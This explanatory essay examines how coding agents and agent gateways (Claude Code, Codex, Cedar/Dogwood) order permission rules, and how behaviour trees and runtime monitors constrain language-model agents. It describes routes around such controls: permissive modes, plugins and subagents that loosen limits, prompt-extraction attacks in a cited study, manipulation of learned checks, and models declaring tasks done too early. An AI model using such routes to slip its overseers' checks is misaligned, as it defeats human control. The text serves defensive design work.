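4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve entire classes of calls.
5. Allow rules approve any call that matches.
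6. A callback, a function in the developer's application, decides whatever is left.

Being more specific doesn't give a rule higher priority in this order. If a hook returns "allow", Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules, so a hook can skip an ordinary permission prompt but cannot override a deny rule.

The shop's refund limit belongs in step 1. Claude Code's rules can compare an argument with fixed text or a wildcard pattern, but they can't express "above 500". A hook is ordinary code, so it can force a prompt when the amount exceeds the limit.

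If a developer puts the limit in the callback instead, it stops working once somebody adds the refund tool to the allow rules to cut down on prompts. Step 5 then approves every refund, and the callback never runs. Anthropic warns that checks in the callback are "silently bypassed" for such tools, and one version of its development kit prints a warning when it detects this configuration. A limit that must always hold has to come before any step that can approve the call.

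Two features weaken the order. The first is the mod, plugin code that can answer permission checks after the hooks have run. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no administrator settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. If either is present, the refusal stands by default. The popular summary "deny always wins" is therefore true for most companies but not for every individual user.

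The sandbox also changes the order. By default, a sandboxed command runs without a prompt even if an ask rule covers all shell commands, because Claude Code treats the sandbox as a substitute for the prompt. An ask rule for a specific command, such as `git push`, still applies.

### Codex and the way out of the sandbox

OpenAI describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask first. The operating system enforces the sandbox, according to slides from UT Austin. The separation is useful because a company can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. Under the approval policy `never`, Codex doesn't stop to ask, but its commands remain confined unless somebody has also chosen the mode that removes the sandbox.

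Rules in Codex control which commands can run outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which in May 2026 still called the feature experimental, each rule specifies the first words of a command and one of three decisions. "Forbidden" blocks the command, "prompt" asks each time, and "allow" runs it outside the sandbox without asking. When several rules match, Codex applies the most restrictive decision. If a simple command line chains several commands, Codex checks each one separately and applies the strictest result to the whole line, so a rule allowing `git add` does not also allow a deletion chained to it.

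An allow rule in Codex grants much more than it would in most permission systems. A command that matches no rule runs inside the sandbox or requires a request to run outside it, while a command that matches an allow rule runs without a sandbox. In Claude Code, an allow rule mainly removes a prompt. The command still starts in the sandbox if the user has turned it on, although the rule can also approve a later retry outside. A developer who copies a list of harmless-looking allow rules from Claude Code to Codex would therefore grant more access than before.

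Codex may also suggest a rule when it requests permission to leave the sandbox. Fixed code enforces the rule, but the suggestion comes from the system that the rule will restrict. OpenAI advises users to review the suggested prefix carefully, and a prefix that is one word too short can allow a whole group of related commands.

### Cedar, where the order of the rules doesn't matter

Cedar is an open-source policy language that Amazon developed and uses in AgentCore's gateway. A policy either permits or forbids a set of requests. With $P$ as the set of permit policies and $F$ as the set of forbid policies, the gateway lets a request $r$ through when

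$$\big(\exists\, p \in P : p \text{ matches } r\big) \;\land\; \big(\nexists\, f \in F : f \text{ matches } r\big).$$

A request passes only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. AWS illustrates this with one policy that permits refunds below 500 and another that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A refund of 120 on last week's order passes. A refund of 120 on a four-month-old order fails because the second policy forbids it. A refund of 740 fails on any order because no policy permits it. The gateway gets the same result whichever policy it reads first. AWS also says that system state makes no difference, which is true only if the current time counts as part of the request, because the 90-day rule depends on it.

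A policy that can only permit or forbid can't ask a person for approval, as the shop's rule 2 requires. The shop would have to collect the approval elsewhere and have a policy check for it. AgentCore now supports a second language, Dogwood, whose policies can depend on earlier events in the session.

Leaving aside permission modes and the two exceptions in Claude Code, all three products follow the same pattern. Let 0 stand for allow, 1 for ask and 2 for deny. If rule $i$ applies when $c_i(r)$ is true and has the outcome $d_i$, the decision is

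$$D(r) = \begin{cases} \max\{d_i : c_i(r)\} & \text{if at least one rule applies,} \\ d_0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is still a fixed-priority list, but each rule's outcome determines its rank, so whoever writes the rules doesn't rank them by hand. The products differ mainly in $d_0$, the result when no rule applies. Cedar denies the request. Codex keeps the command in the sandbox or asks for approval, depending on the approval policy. In Claude Code, the result depends on the kind of action and the permission mode.

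### A broad prohibition against a narrow permission

Suppose the shop keeps its sales files in Amazon's cloud. The security team forbids the agent to use `aws`, the command-line program for that cloud. Later, a developer wants the agent to list the stored files, a read-only operation, and adds a permission for `aws s3 ls`. In Claude Code, these are the deny rule `Bash(aws *)` and the allow rule `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, a pair Anthropic uses as an example. In Codex, one rule forbids commands beginning with `aws` and another allows those beginning with `aws s3 ls`. For Cedar, assume the gateway offers the same storage functions as separate tools, with one policy that forbids them all and another that permits the listing.

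| Order | List files | Delete a file | Delete a file, without the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Blocked | Blocked | Asks (Manual mode) |
| Codex | Blocked | Blocked | Stays in the sandbox, or asks to leave it |
| Cedar | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Most specific rule wins | Runs | Blocked | Depends on the default |

The design in the last row gives the developer exactly what they wanted, and many people would expect it, because an exception in ordinary language is usually narrower than the rule it modifies. None of the three products uses it here, and I think the formula for $D(r)$ shows why.

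Adding an allow rule can only change the result for calls that no other rule covers, because the highest value wins and allow is the lowest. Adding a deny rule can only make the system stricter. The security team can therefore write its prohibition once and know that it holds, without reading the rules that developers add later. Under "most specific wins", a narrower permission overrides the prohibition, so the team would have to read every rule in every project, including new ones.

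Specificity can also fail to settle which rule wins. Suppose one rule permits `aws s3 *` and another forbids `aws * --recursive`. A recursive S3 copy matches both, and neither pattern contains the other. The system then needs a second tie-breaker, and whoever writes the rules has to predict how it will work. More fundamentally, how narrow a pattern is has nothing to do with how much harm a call could cause.

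The drawback is that nobody can write an exception as a separate rule. One level down, a pair of rules in Claude Code or Codex also can't express "ask before any `aws` command, except for listing files". The shop has three ways around this.

One solution is to drop the broad prohibition and rely on the default. This is natural in Cedar, where a single permit for the listing tool leaves all other tools blocked. In Claude Code, it requires a mode that refuses anything the rules don't allow.

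It can split the prohibition into smaller ones that forbid deleting, copying and so on, but not listing. This works until Amazon adds a command that none of the smaller prohibitions cover.

The exception can also be written into the prohibition itself. In Cedar, an `unless` clause does this, so the policy would forbid all storage tools unless the tool is the one that lists files. The separate permit for that tool then takes effect. In Claude Code, a hook can block every `aws` command except `aws s3 ls`. Claude Code's file rules also support exceptions. If a deny list contains `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)`, the agent cannot read any file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. Order matters here, because the exception has no effect if it comes first. The exception also applies only to rules from the same source, so a project cannot use it to allow access to a file that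 an administrator has blocked.

In all these cases, whoever controls a prohibition also controls its exceptions, which is the main practical difference from "most specific wins". This suits an organisation where one team writes the prohibitions and another wants exceptions. It is less convenient for a single developer, who may delete a prohibition that gets in the way.

Exceptions inside a rule are easy to get wrong. In another of AWS's examples, a policy permits bulk discounts unless the order contains a limited edition. An editor changes the clause to "unless the order contains a limited edition and exceeds 200 items". The added condition narrows the exception and so widens the permission, although it looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. In a forbid policy, the same edit would widen the prohibition.

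AWS checks for such mistakes by translating policies into mathematical formulas. The analysis can show that a change makes a policy more permissive, or that a permission can never take effect because a prohibition covers it. If it finds such an error while a developer is attaching policies to a gateway, the operation fails with an explanation. Without this check, the developer in the example might believe for weeks that the agent is allowed to list files. Codex has a simpler check, in which an author adds examples of commands that should and shouldn't match a rule, and Codex tests them when it loads the file. Neither method can determine whether the author chose the right limit.

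### Modes that skip prompts

Permission modes let a Claude Code user choose how often the program asks for approval. The second column below follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as of September 2026.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Effect of an allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | Removes a prompt |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Removes a prompt for other actions |
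| `plan` | Reads, and commands that a classifier approves | Can approve a command, but not a file edit |
| `auto` | Everything, subject to background checks | Skips the classifier, if the rule is narrow |
| `dontAsk` | Only pre-approved tools | Determines what may run |
| `bypassPermissions` | Everything | None |

Most of the last column is explained by the mode's position in the six steps, after the deny and ask rules and before the allow rules. In `bypassPermissions`, step 4 approves almost every call that reaches it, so those calls never get to the allow rules or the callback. Anthropic states that if a developer allows only the `Read` tool and then selects this mode, the agent can still run shell commands and edit files. Deny rules still apply because Claude Code checks them before the mode.

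`dontAsk` instead turns each permission prompt into a refusal and skips the callback, so the agent may do only what the allow rules list, plus actions that never need approval, such as reading files in the working directory. This is the closest Claude Code comes to Cedar's default. The same allow list can therefore be the whole boundary in one mode and have no effect in another.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a learned classifier. Anthropic made it the default for terminal sessions on every plan in version 2.1.283. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as one for all shell commands, because they would let the model run arbitrary code without review.

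A mode can also turn an enforced priority into one that the model is only instructed to follow. In plan mode, Claude Code normally blocks file edits until the user approves a plan. If the user started an interactive terminal session with `bypassPermissions` available, Claude Code still instructs the model to plan without editing, but any edit the model attempts runs without asking the user for permission. The status bar shows plan mode in both cases.

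Some actions need a person's approval even in `bypassPermissions`. In September 2026 these included anything that matches an ask rule and recognised attempts to delete critical directories, such as the user's home directory. By late November Anthropic had added a setting that turns off the prompt for such deletions in this mode. It works only under certain conditions, and a deny or ask rule for shell commands disables the setting. Still, a company whose September procedures assumed that no mode could skip this prompt would have had to revise them two months later.

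### What subagents inherit

A subagent is a second agent loop that the main model starts for part of a task, often with its own instructions. If subagents don't inherit the main model's restrictions, the model could avoid a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

Claude Code subagents inherit four modes from the main session: `plan`, `acceptEdits`, `auto` and `bypassPermissions`. If the main session is in `plan` mode, a subagent that the developer defined with `acceptEdits` still runs in `plan` mode, and its edits still need approval. Inheritance can also loosen restrictions. A main session in `bypassPermissions` gives its subagents full access, even though the developer may have tested them less than the main agent, and Anthropic warns that they may behave in a less constrained way.

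If the main session is in Manual mode or `dontAsk`, a subagent runs in the mode set in its definition, so it can have more freedom than the agent that started it. For example, a subagent with `acceptEdits` can edit files without a prompt when the main agent would have to ask or would be refused. Claude Code never applies `bypassPermissions` from a definition, but a developer who wants to prevent the other cases has to check each definition. Deny rules are safer because they block in every mode, and a rule such as `Agent(Explore)` can stop the model from starting a particular subagent.

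A gateway checks each request that arrives, whichever loop produced it, so it needs no rule for inheritance as long as the subagent's calls also go through it. It still needs the identity of the user the subagent is acting for, since its policies may depend on it.

### Settings that users cannot loosen

The user can also undo a restriction by editing a rule or choosing a more permissive mode. Both coding agents let an administrator prevent this.

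In Claude Code, administrators deploy managed settings, which rank above user, project and command-line settings. For most settings, the highest-ranked value applies. For permission rules, a deny rule from any level blocks the call, so users can add to the company's prohibitions but cannot remove any. An administrator who wants full control can make managed settings the only settings source of permission rules and disable `bypassPermissions` and auto mode.

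Project files need separate treatment because a developer who downloads a repository also downloads any Claude Code settings in it, which a stranger may have written. Claude Code applies the repository's deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent, but applies its allow rules only after the developer has reviewed them and trusted the folder. It also ignores a project setting that would start the session in `auto` or `bypassPermissions`. Codex loads a project's rules, including restrictive ones, only when the user has trusted the project's configuration.

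Codex lets administrators set both requirements and defaults. Requirements override every default, and OpenAI notes that the interface prevents users from selecting a conflicting value. In OpenAI's example, an administrator permits only the approval policy `on-request` and only the sandbox modes that confine the agent to reading or to writing in its workspace, so users cannot turn off prompts or remove the sandbox. The example also requires a prompt whenever Codex starts a shell, which covers scripts too complex for Codex to split into separate commands. Users can change an administrator's defaults during a session, so if the shop's sandbox has to stay on, it belongs in the requirements.

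## Can a reactive planner run a language model as one of its parts?

A reactive planner can run a language model as one of its parts, and the shop's tree already does. Its fourth branch calls the model when no proposal is pending, and the three branches to the left are ordinary code. How much this limits the agent depends on what happens to the model's output and whether any higher-priority branch relies on the model's judgement.

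### The model as an action

*Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) introduced Dendron, a Python library for building behavior trees. When the tree ticks one of Dendron's language model actions, the action reads its input from a blackboard, a store of named values that all nodes share. It runs the model on that input and writes the generated text back to the blackboard. In Kelley's chat agent, other nodes then split the text into sentences and turn them into speech.

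A model in this position can't change the order of the branches, and its text has no effect until another node uses it. In the shop, that node is code that checks the amount of a refund before paying it. The tree has weaker control if the leaf contains a complete agent loop with its own tools. It can start and halt the loop, but the loop's tool calls don't pass through the tree, so they need a separate gate.

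A model often takes seconds to answer. As with any long action, its leaf should return Running at once so that the next tick can halt it. The scaffold must also discard any answer that arrives after the halt. Otherwise, a refund proposed before the halt could become a pending call once the tree runs again.

### The model as a condition

A Dendron tree can also use a model to choose a branch. A condition node gives the model a multiple-choice question, computes the probability the model assigns to each answer, and picks the most probable one. The programmer specifies which answers count as Success. The chat agent uses such a node to detect when the user is ending the conversation. The node recognises "peace out!", which a short list of phrases would miss, as well as "Goodbye".

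The branches still have a fixed order, but a learned judgement now determines which one runs. Suppose the shop replaced the test "refund above 500?" with the question "does this refund look suspicious?". The rule would still be second in the list, but a customer who could get the model to answer "no" would get past it. The wording of the options also matters. Kelley describes a known problem in which a model assigns a high probability to a synonym that isn't among the options. If "computer" is an option but the model gives more probability to "PC", the probability of "computer" falls and a wrong option may win.

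Kelley tested a learned condition on six small open models. Each model's instructions contained a password and told the model not to reveal it. Kelley wrote six prompts that tried to extract the password and had GPT-4 produce 20 variations of each, for 120 attacks. On their own, the models protected the password in 23.3% to 80.0% of the attacks. In the tree, a condition used a model to check whether the user was requesting the prompt or the password, and if so, a separate action handled the message. When the same model served as both condition and responder, the tree protected the password in 95.8% to 100% of the attacks.

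This is a large improvement, but Kelley goes too far in calling it evidence that behaviour trees can provide safety guarantees. In a second configuration, the model that had been best at recognising attacks served as the condition for all six responders. Five of them protected the password at least 95.8% of the time, but the sixth did so only 55.8% of the time. All six had the same condition and faced the same attacks, so a weak condition doesn't easily explain the sixth responder's lower rate. Kelley does not identify the cause.

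The defence rate also counts only attacks, so a tree that treated every message as an attack would score 100%. One of the models scored 100% when it filled both roles, but it was barely better than chance at telling attacks from harmless prompts, so it may have flagged almost everything.

Fixed code would have been enough for this task. Kelley identified leaks by comparing the model's output with the known password. If the tree had made the same comparison before sending each reply, it would have stopped every leak counted in the study, though not a password spelled out letter by letter. A learned condition is more useful where no such test exists, such as detecting that a customer is threatening legal action. It is safest where it can only add a refusal. If the shop puts the suspicion question before its fixed rules and keeps the limit of 500, a wrong answer may block an honest customer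 but can't release 740.

### A guarantee that survives an unreliable controller

Sprague and Ögren (2018) showed mathematically when a tree's guarantees still hold with a model as one of its actions, in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*. They considered physical systems with three controllers. A safety controller keeps the system out of an unsafe region. A model-based controller, which engineers design from the system's equations, provably reaches the goal. A data-driven controller, which is a trained neural network, may be more efficient but has no proven guarantees.

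```
Sequence
├─ Safety controller
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ Running cost too high?
│  └─ Data-driven controller
└─ Model-based controller
```

When the system gets too close to the unsafe region, the safety controller returns Running and nothing to its right gets a tick. Once the system is far enough away, the safety controller returns Success and the Sequence moves on to its next child. A running total, such as elapsed time, limits the network's use. While the total is below the limit, the Condition fails and the Fallback ticks the network. When the total reaches the limit or the network has reached the goal, the Fallback succeeds and the model-based controller takes over.

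Let $O$ be the unsafe region, $S$ the states in which the safety controller returns Success, $C$ the states in which the budget is used up, and $G$ the goal. For a state $x$ outside $O$, the tree runs

$$\begin{cases} \text{the safety controller} & \text{if } x \notin S, \\ \text{the network} & \text{if } x \in S \text{ and } x \notin C \cup G, \\ \text{the model-based controller} & \text{if } x \in S \cap (C \cup G). \end{cases}$$

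The guarantee needs three assumptions:

1. From every state outside $O$, the safety controller brings the system into $S$ within a time $\tau_S$, without entering $O$.
2. From every state in some region $B$, the model-based controller reaches $G$ within a time $\tau_M$, without leaving $B$.
3. If the system hasn't reached the goal by a time $T$, the budget is used up and stays used up.

If $S = G \cup B$ also holds, then a system that starts outside $O$ never enters it and reaches the goal within $T + \tau_S + \tau_M$.

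The proof uses no property of the network, which can take any action while the system is in $S$. If the network drives the system out of $S$, the safety controller takes over in the margin between $S$ and $O$, and by the first assumption it can always return the system to $S$ from there. A bad network may cause this many times, but only until $T$. After that, the safety controller may have to bring the system back once more, and then the model-based controller completes the task.

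The condition on $S$ prevents the controllers from working against each other. If $S$ extended beyond $G \cup B$, the model-based controller might take over in a state from which it can't reach the goal. If $S$ were smaller, the safety controller might interrupt it on the way there. An exact match is hard to design and verify, so Sprague and Ögren prove a second version with two regions. The switch works as a latch, so the safety controller starts when the system leaves the larger region and continues until the system is inside the smaller one.

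The worked example is a cart that has to swing a pole upright. The network, with three hidden layers of 50 nodes, learned to imitate optimal runs from 354,918 pairs of states and control inputs. Suppose the track extends a distance $y_m$ to each side and the cart can accelerate or brake at up to $u_m$. A cart that starts at rest in the middle and accelerates as hard as it can must begin braking at $y_m/2$, when its speed is $\sqrt{u_m y_m}$, to stop just at the end. The tree therefore lets the network drive only while the cart is within $y_m/2$ of the middle and moving no faster than $\sqrt{u_m y_m}$.

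The first assumption is the hardest to meet because software actions usually take effect too quickly for a safety controller to stop them partway. The cart must cross the outer half of the track before it can reach the end, but a refund is paid in a single call. A safety controller also can't undo the disclosure once an email has revealed a customer's address.

The shop can create a margin in two ways. It can use the gate, if the gate can detect a bad call while the call is still pending. The shop can also delay the effect, for instance by having the payment provider hold each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel it.

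$O$ is also harder to define for text, because code can recognise a refund above 500 but not every misleading reply. Kelley suggests that one could treat text generation as a dynamical system whose state consists of the tokens and the network's internal activations, but leaves it to future work to confirm that the method gives useful bounds.

The third assumption is easy to meet with a limit on time or model calls. The second has no good counterpart, since nobody has a provably successful procedure for handling complaints. The shop can hand the conversation to a person when the limit is reached, which may keep the agent safe but no longer guarantees that the customer's problem gets solved.

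### Fixed skills in a robot

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more to decide. The model chooses the next skill, such as navigating to an object or photographing it, and fills in the arguments. Each skill is a behaviour tree that programmers wrote in advance. Before a physical skill starts, code checks preconditions such as whether the target's location is known. On every tick, guards determine whether the skill may continue by checking for cancellation, elapsed time and problems specific to the skill, such as the robot losing track of its position. The model can't use the arguments to edit a skill or switch off a guard.

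Hübel and colleagues compared this agent with several others on 161 tasks in a text simulation. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it completed 51.6% of the tasks, compared with 41.4% for ReAct, a standard loop in which the model reasons before each action. With a 27-billion-parameter model, both completed 62.9%. These results don't measure how well the trees restrict the model, because all the agents used the same skills and execution checks. The differences came from how the agents presented choices and feedback to the model. For example, cutting the explanation of a failure down to the skill's name and status lowered success by 2 to 6 percentage points.

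The evidence about limits comes from tests on a four-legged Spot robot, which ran a 9-billion-parameter model onboard. A guard prevented the robot from pressing an object before surveying its surroundings. At a simulated battery level of 9%, the system blocked navigation from starting. When the simulated level fell to 5% during a walk, the system blocked further motion and commanded the robot to sit down. Across nine interventions while the robot was moving, the commanded velocity fell to zero a median of 19 milliseconds after the system accepted the intervention. The system did this without waiting for the model, whose next action came 3.2 to 3.9 seconds later in the trials where it continued the task.

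The tests included only nine interventions, and the robot's body took longer to stop than the command did. They showed that the guards work when triggered, but not that they cover every harmful action. In one task, the robot photographed the right display but misread small clock faces and reported the wrong time, and no guard checked whether the report was true. Overall, the robot completed 11 of 15 trials, with an operator approving its motion.

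The design loses flexibility because every new ability needs a programmer. Choosing one skill at a time can also be slow. Hübel and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, using ordinary function calls instead of the trees. Wiping a surface took 101 regular calls. An agent that wrote a program with a loop completed 14 of 20 trials, while BT-Agent completed none within its time limit. But in restacking three cubes, where each step depended on the order the robot observed, BT-Agent completed 15 of 20 trials and the program-writing agent completed 4.

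### Choices for one stage at a time

In *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026), a fixed tree also controls the order of the work. For example, it divides putting an object in a bin into three stages: acquiring, transporting and depositing the object. At each stage, the model sees only the actions and arguments for that stage and chooses among them. Separate code then checks whether the stage has succeeded. The model can report that the task is complete, but its report doesn't move the tree forward.

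Wake and Wagle tested the effect of these two restrictions by saving the scores that a 3-billion-parameter model gave to each option at 15 points in a block-stacking task, then replaying them under different rules. With both restrictions in place, there were no errors. When the actions from all stages were available at once, "done" scored highest in 10 of the 15 states, before the robot had finished. When the model's own report could end the task, the run ended too early in the same 10 states. Because the scores never changed, the restrictions alone account for the difference. The sample is too small and selective to show how often such errors would occur in practice. In complete runs of four manipulation tasks, the code blocked seven of the model's eight requests to finish because the task wasn't done.

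Restricting the choices also helped the model succeed. In a task with four objects, the robot completed 18 of 30 runs when the model saw only the current stage's options, and none when it saw all of them. The tree rejected actions from the wrong stage in both cases, but the model kept proposing them when it saw the full list. Wake and Wagle note that hiding the invalid options from the full list would have the same effect. The shop could, for instance, leave the refund tool off the tool list until the agent has looked up the order.

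Keeping actions in order doesn't guarantee success, however. In a kitchen navigation task, the tree prevented all out-of-order actions, but the robot completed only one of ten runs because its route planner usually failed at the first destination.

A short list of options causes trouble when none is right. Wake and Wagle let the model abstain. It did so in 28 of the 30 test cases without a valid option, but chose the correct value in only 17 of the 30 that had one. In the shop, a customer may want something the tree's author didn't foresee. A button that brings in a person would be more reliable than expecting the model to notice that every option is wrong.

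### Trees built from past runs

Writing behaviour trees by hand takes time, so *Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the logs of software agents. Each node of this gated behaviour tree stands for a short series of tool calls that worked before, such as inspecting a failing test and opening the file it refers to. The model proposes its next step in words, a program finds the child node with the most similar description, and the model carries out that node's step. Control moves from a node to one of its children, whereas an ordinary behaviour tree rechecks its branches from the left at every tick.

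Gates check high-risk calls, such as deleting files or sending data over the network. Some gates apply everywhere and others only at nodes involved in earlier accidents. Once a gate has rejected a recorded unsafe situation, no later version may allow it. New nodes also inherit their parent's gates, so the tree can grow without loosening them. This protects against repeating known accidents, but not against accidents missing from the logs.

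Li and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and WebArena has 812 tasks on websites. A violation is any breach of the test environment's safety specification.

| Setup | SWE-bench Verified, solved | Runs with violations | WebArena, solved | Runs with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 34.6% | 14 | 19.7% | 28 |
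| General gates only | 38.8% | 4 | 19.3% | 7 |
| Gates and tree | 50.2% | 2 | 53.0% | 3 |
| Gates and tree, after repairs from failed runs | 73.6% | 1 | 66.9% | 2 |

The general gates prevented most of the violations but had little effect on success, which the tree greatly increased. Violations fell further with the tree, from 4 to 1 and from 7 to 2, but these drops are too small to conclude much about its effect on safety. The tree may matter more in tests designed to provoke harm. On Agent-SafetyBench, where higher scores are better, the general gates raised the score from 44.2 to 56.8, and the complete system reached 72.3.

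The tree is a weak limit because the model can escape it by proposing an unusual step. If no child resembles the proposed step, the system preserves some flexibility by letting the model explore freely for a while, with only the general gates in force. The tree also doesn't help with unfamiliar tasks. It covered 86% of the software problems, and the agent solved 80.2% of those. Of the 70 problems the tree didn't cover, the agent solved 23, the same number as the original agent.

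Some of the gates are also learned conditions. They send the content of a call to a classifier, which Li and colleagues describe as deterministic because it runs without random sampling. The same content should then always get the same verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. Li and colleagues also claim that clever prompting can't get around the gates. This is convincing for code that reads a file path or a domain name, but less so for a classifier that reads text the model has written.

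### When the model writes the tree

The fixed designs all need someone, or a set of logs, to supply the structure in advance. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, let the model create it during the task. The tree begins as a single node that runs the model on the overall goal. If the goal is too complex, the model can expand the tree with an action of the form

$$a = (f, [g_1, \dots, g_K]),$$

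where $f$ is a Sequence, Fallback or Parallel node and each $g_i$ is a subgoal in plain language. Every subgoal gets its own model node, which can act or expand the tree further. On 100 simulated household tasks, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 reached the goal in 61% of cases with this method and 31% with ReAct. Both versions had a shared memory of where objects were.

Choi and colleagues designed their system to improve planning, and their result supports it for that purpose, but the design wouldn't restrict the shop's agent. The control nodes follow fixed rules, but the model chooses what goes in them. It could, for example, write a Fallback that pays a refund whenever the request for approval fails. A model node also reports success by generating the word "done", so a Sequence can move on without any other check that the step is finished. The shop could still use such a tree as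 a leaf of its own fixed tree, with the gate checking every call.

*From Subsumption to Semantic Mediation* (2025) replaces the arbiter with a language model called the Generative Orchestrator. Brooks's layers become four kinds of agents, ranging from simple reflexes to agents that weigh benefits and drawbacks. The orchestrator interprets their outputs and combines them into one action. The paper illustrates this with an autonomous driving scenario, reproduced in a Python prototype. The orchestrator can generate an explanation for the action, and it may produce a sensible compromise that no fixed ranking would.

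But then the top level is no longer fixed. If a reflex agent detects a pedestrian and orders the car to brake, its order becomes one of several inputs for the model to interpret. The car would need a protected line from the reflex agent to the brakes, like the halt line in Brooks's robot, and the model would settle only conflicts where a wrong answer is tolerable.

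## Which limits can be written and enforced as rules over actions?

A gate's decision can depend on the calls the agent has made and the one it is proposing, but not on what the agent will do next. This limits what the gate can enforce, however good the rules are.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor's decisions depend only on the steps taken so far in the current run. If a policy rejects a short run but accepts a longer one that begins with the same steps, the monitor has to block both, because the program might stop where the short run ends.

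Let $P(\sigma)$ be true when the policy accepts run $\sigma$, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$. A policy that such a monitor enforces exactly must satisfy

$$\neg P(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg P(\tau\sigma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i: \neg P(\sigma[..i])$$

for every finite run $\tau$ and every run $\sigma$. The condition on the left means that later steps never repair a violation, and the one on the right that every violation shows after finitely many steps. Policies that meet both are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The shop's rule against refunds above 500 without approval is one, because any run that breaks it does so at a definite call.

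"Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good happens at some point. Even after a week of silence, an answer tomorrow would still satisfy it, so the monitor can never detect a violation at any step. Stopping the agent would ensure that no answer comes.

A deadline turns this into a safety property. Schneider makes the same point about waiting for a shared resource, where "nobody waits longer than a fixed time" is a safety property but "nobody waits forever" is not. However, monitors cannot enforce every safety property. If the shop promises an answer within an hour, the promise is broken when the hour passes, and no monitor can stop time from passing. The shop's scaffold can only act beforehand, for example by alerting a member of staff after 50 minutes.

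Ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, so several monitors in a row enforce all their policies together. The shop can therefore write its refund rule and its email rule separately. But a monitor that refuses every call also enforces every safety rule, so figures for prevented violations mean little without figures for completed tasks.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

The shop's gate can refuse a call and let the run continue. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models monitors that can terminate a program, suppress individual actions or insert new ones. These monitors can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties.

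For example, the shop may require that every refund has a matching entry in its accounts. A run with only the refund breaks this rule, but adding the entry later repairs the violation. A monitor that can only terminate the run would have to block the refund. An edit automaton can suppress the refund until the model proposes the entry, and then carry out both. If the entry never comes, the customer doesn't get the money, but the accounts are correct. While the refund is pending, the scaffold must tell the model so, or the model may tell the customer that the shop has paid.

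The monitor could also write the entry itself, because fixed code can build it from the order number and the amount, but such code can't compose the reply that settles a complaint. A monitor that can insert actions can therefore also guarantee that routine duties are done, but in practice not that the whole task is eventually done.

### Three refunds of 400

The shop's refund rule tests one call at a time. If the model proposes three refunds of 400 on the same order, each is below the threshold of 500, and the shop pays 1,200 without asking anyone. A rule that prevents this has to keep track of earlier refunds on the order.

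Schneider's security automata provide one way to write limits as rules over actions. An automaton has states, one or more of which are initial, and transitions that specify how each step of the program changes the state. A monitor follows the program's steps and intervenes if no transition fits the next one. Schneider's example has two states and forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Reading a file moves the automaton into a state that has no transition for sending.

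For refunds, the state can be the total that the agent has paid on an order without approval:

```
     other calls                    other calls
       ┌───┐                          ┌───┐
       │   ▼                          │   ▼
──▶  total 0  ─── refund 400 ──▶  total 400  ─── refund 400 ──▶  no transition
```

With arbitrary amounts there are too many states to draw, but a single variable $t$ can represent them all. It starts at 0, and a refund of $x$ changes it by

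$$t \to t + x \quad \text{if } t + x \le 500,$$

while a refund that would take it above 500 has no transition. Other calls leave $t$ unchanged.

| Proposal | Rule on single calls | Total before the call | Rule on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 400 | Runs | 0 | Runs |
| Refund of 400 | Runs | 400 | Waits for approval |
| Refund of 400 | Runs | 400 | Waits for approval |

The designer still has to decide when the total goes up. If it rises only after the payment provider confirms a refund, and the model proposes two refunds at nearly the same time, the gate may check both against a total of 0. The gate should therefore add the amount when it admits the call, and subtract it again if the provider reports a failure. The total also needs to carry over between conversations, or it will start again at 0 whenever the customer opens a new one.

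### Rules about earlier calls

Amazon's Dogwood language, used to write rules for AgentCore's gateway, extends Cedar with a clause that begins with `when temporal` and can refer to the agent's earlier tool calls, their arguments and their outcomes (InfoQ, 2026). With this clause, a policy can require approval before an action, keep a running total, or stop the agent from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential data.

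According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the policy engine records the events of each session. Because this history covers only one session, enforcing a refund limit per order also requires the shop's payment records. Wiggers reports in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* that AgentCore supports Dogwood, but that the open-source reference interpreter isn't ready for production.

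AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers write rules for many kinds of agent. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to consult the user. A check can use the whole run so far, so it could add up earlier refunds. Other enforcements stop the agent, run an action the developer chose beforehand, or have the model examine its own plan. The last option doesn't set a fixed limit, because it returns the decision to the model.

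Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three types of agent. They tested the coding agent on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 prompts that ask for risky programs. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories where the code turned out not to contain the flaw the prompt had asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. But they flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side-channel weaknesses, which let an observer infer secrets from signs such as timing. A person then reviewed the flagged programs and allowed some to run after judging them harmless.

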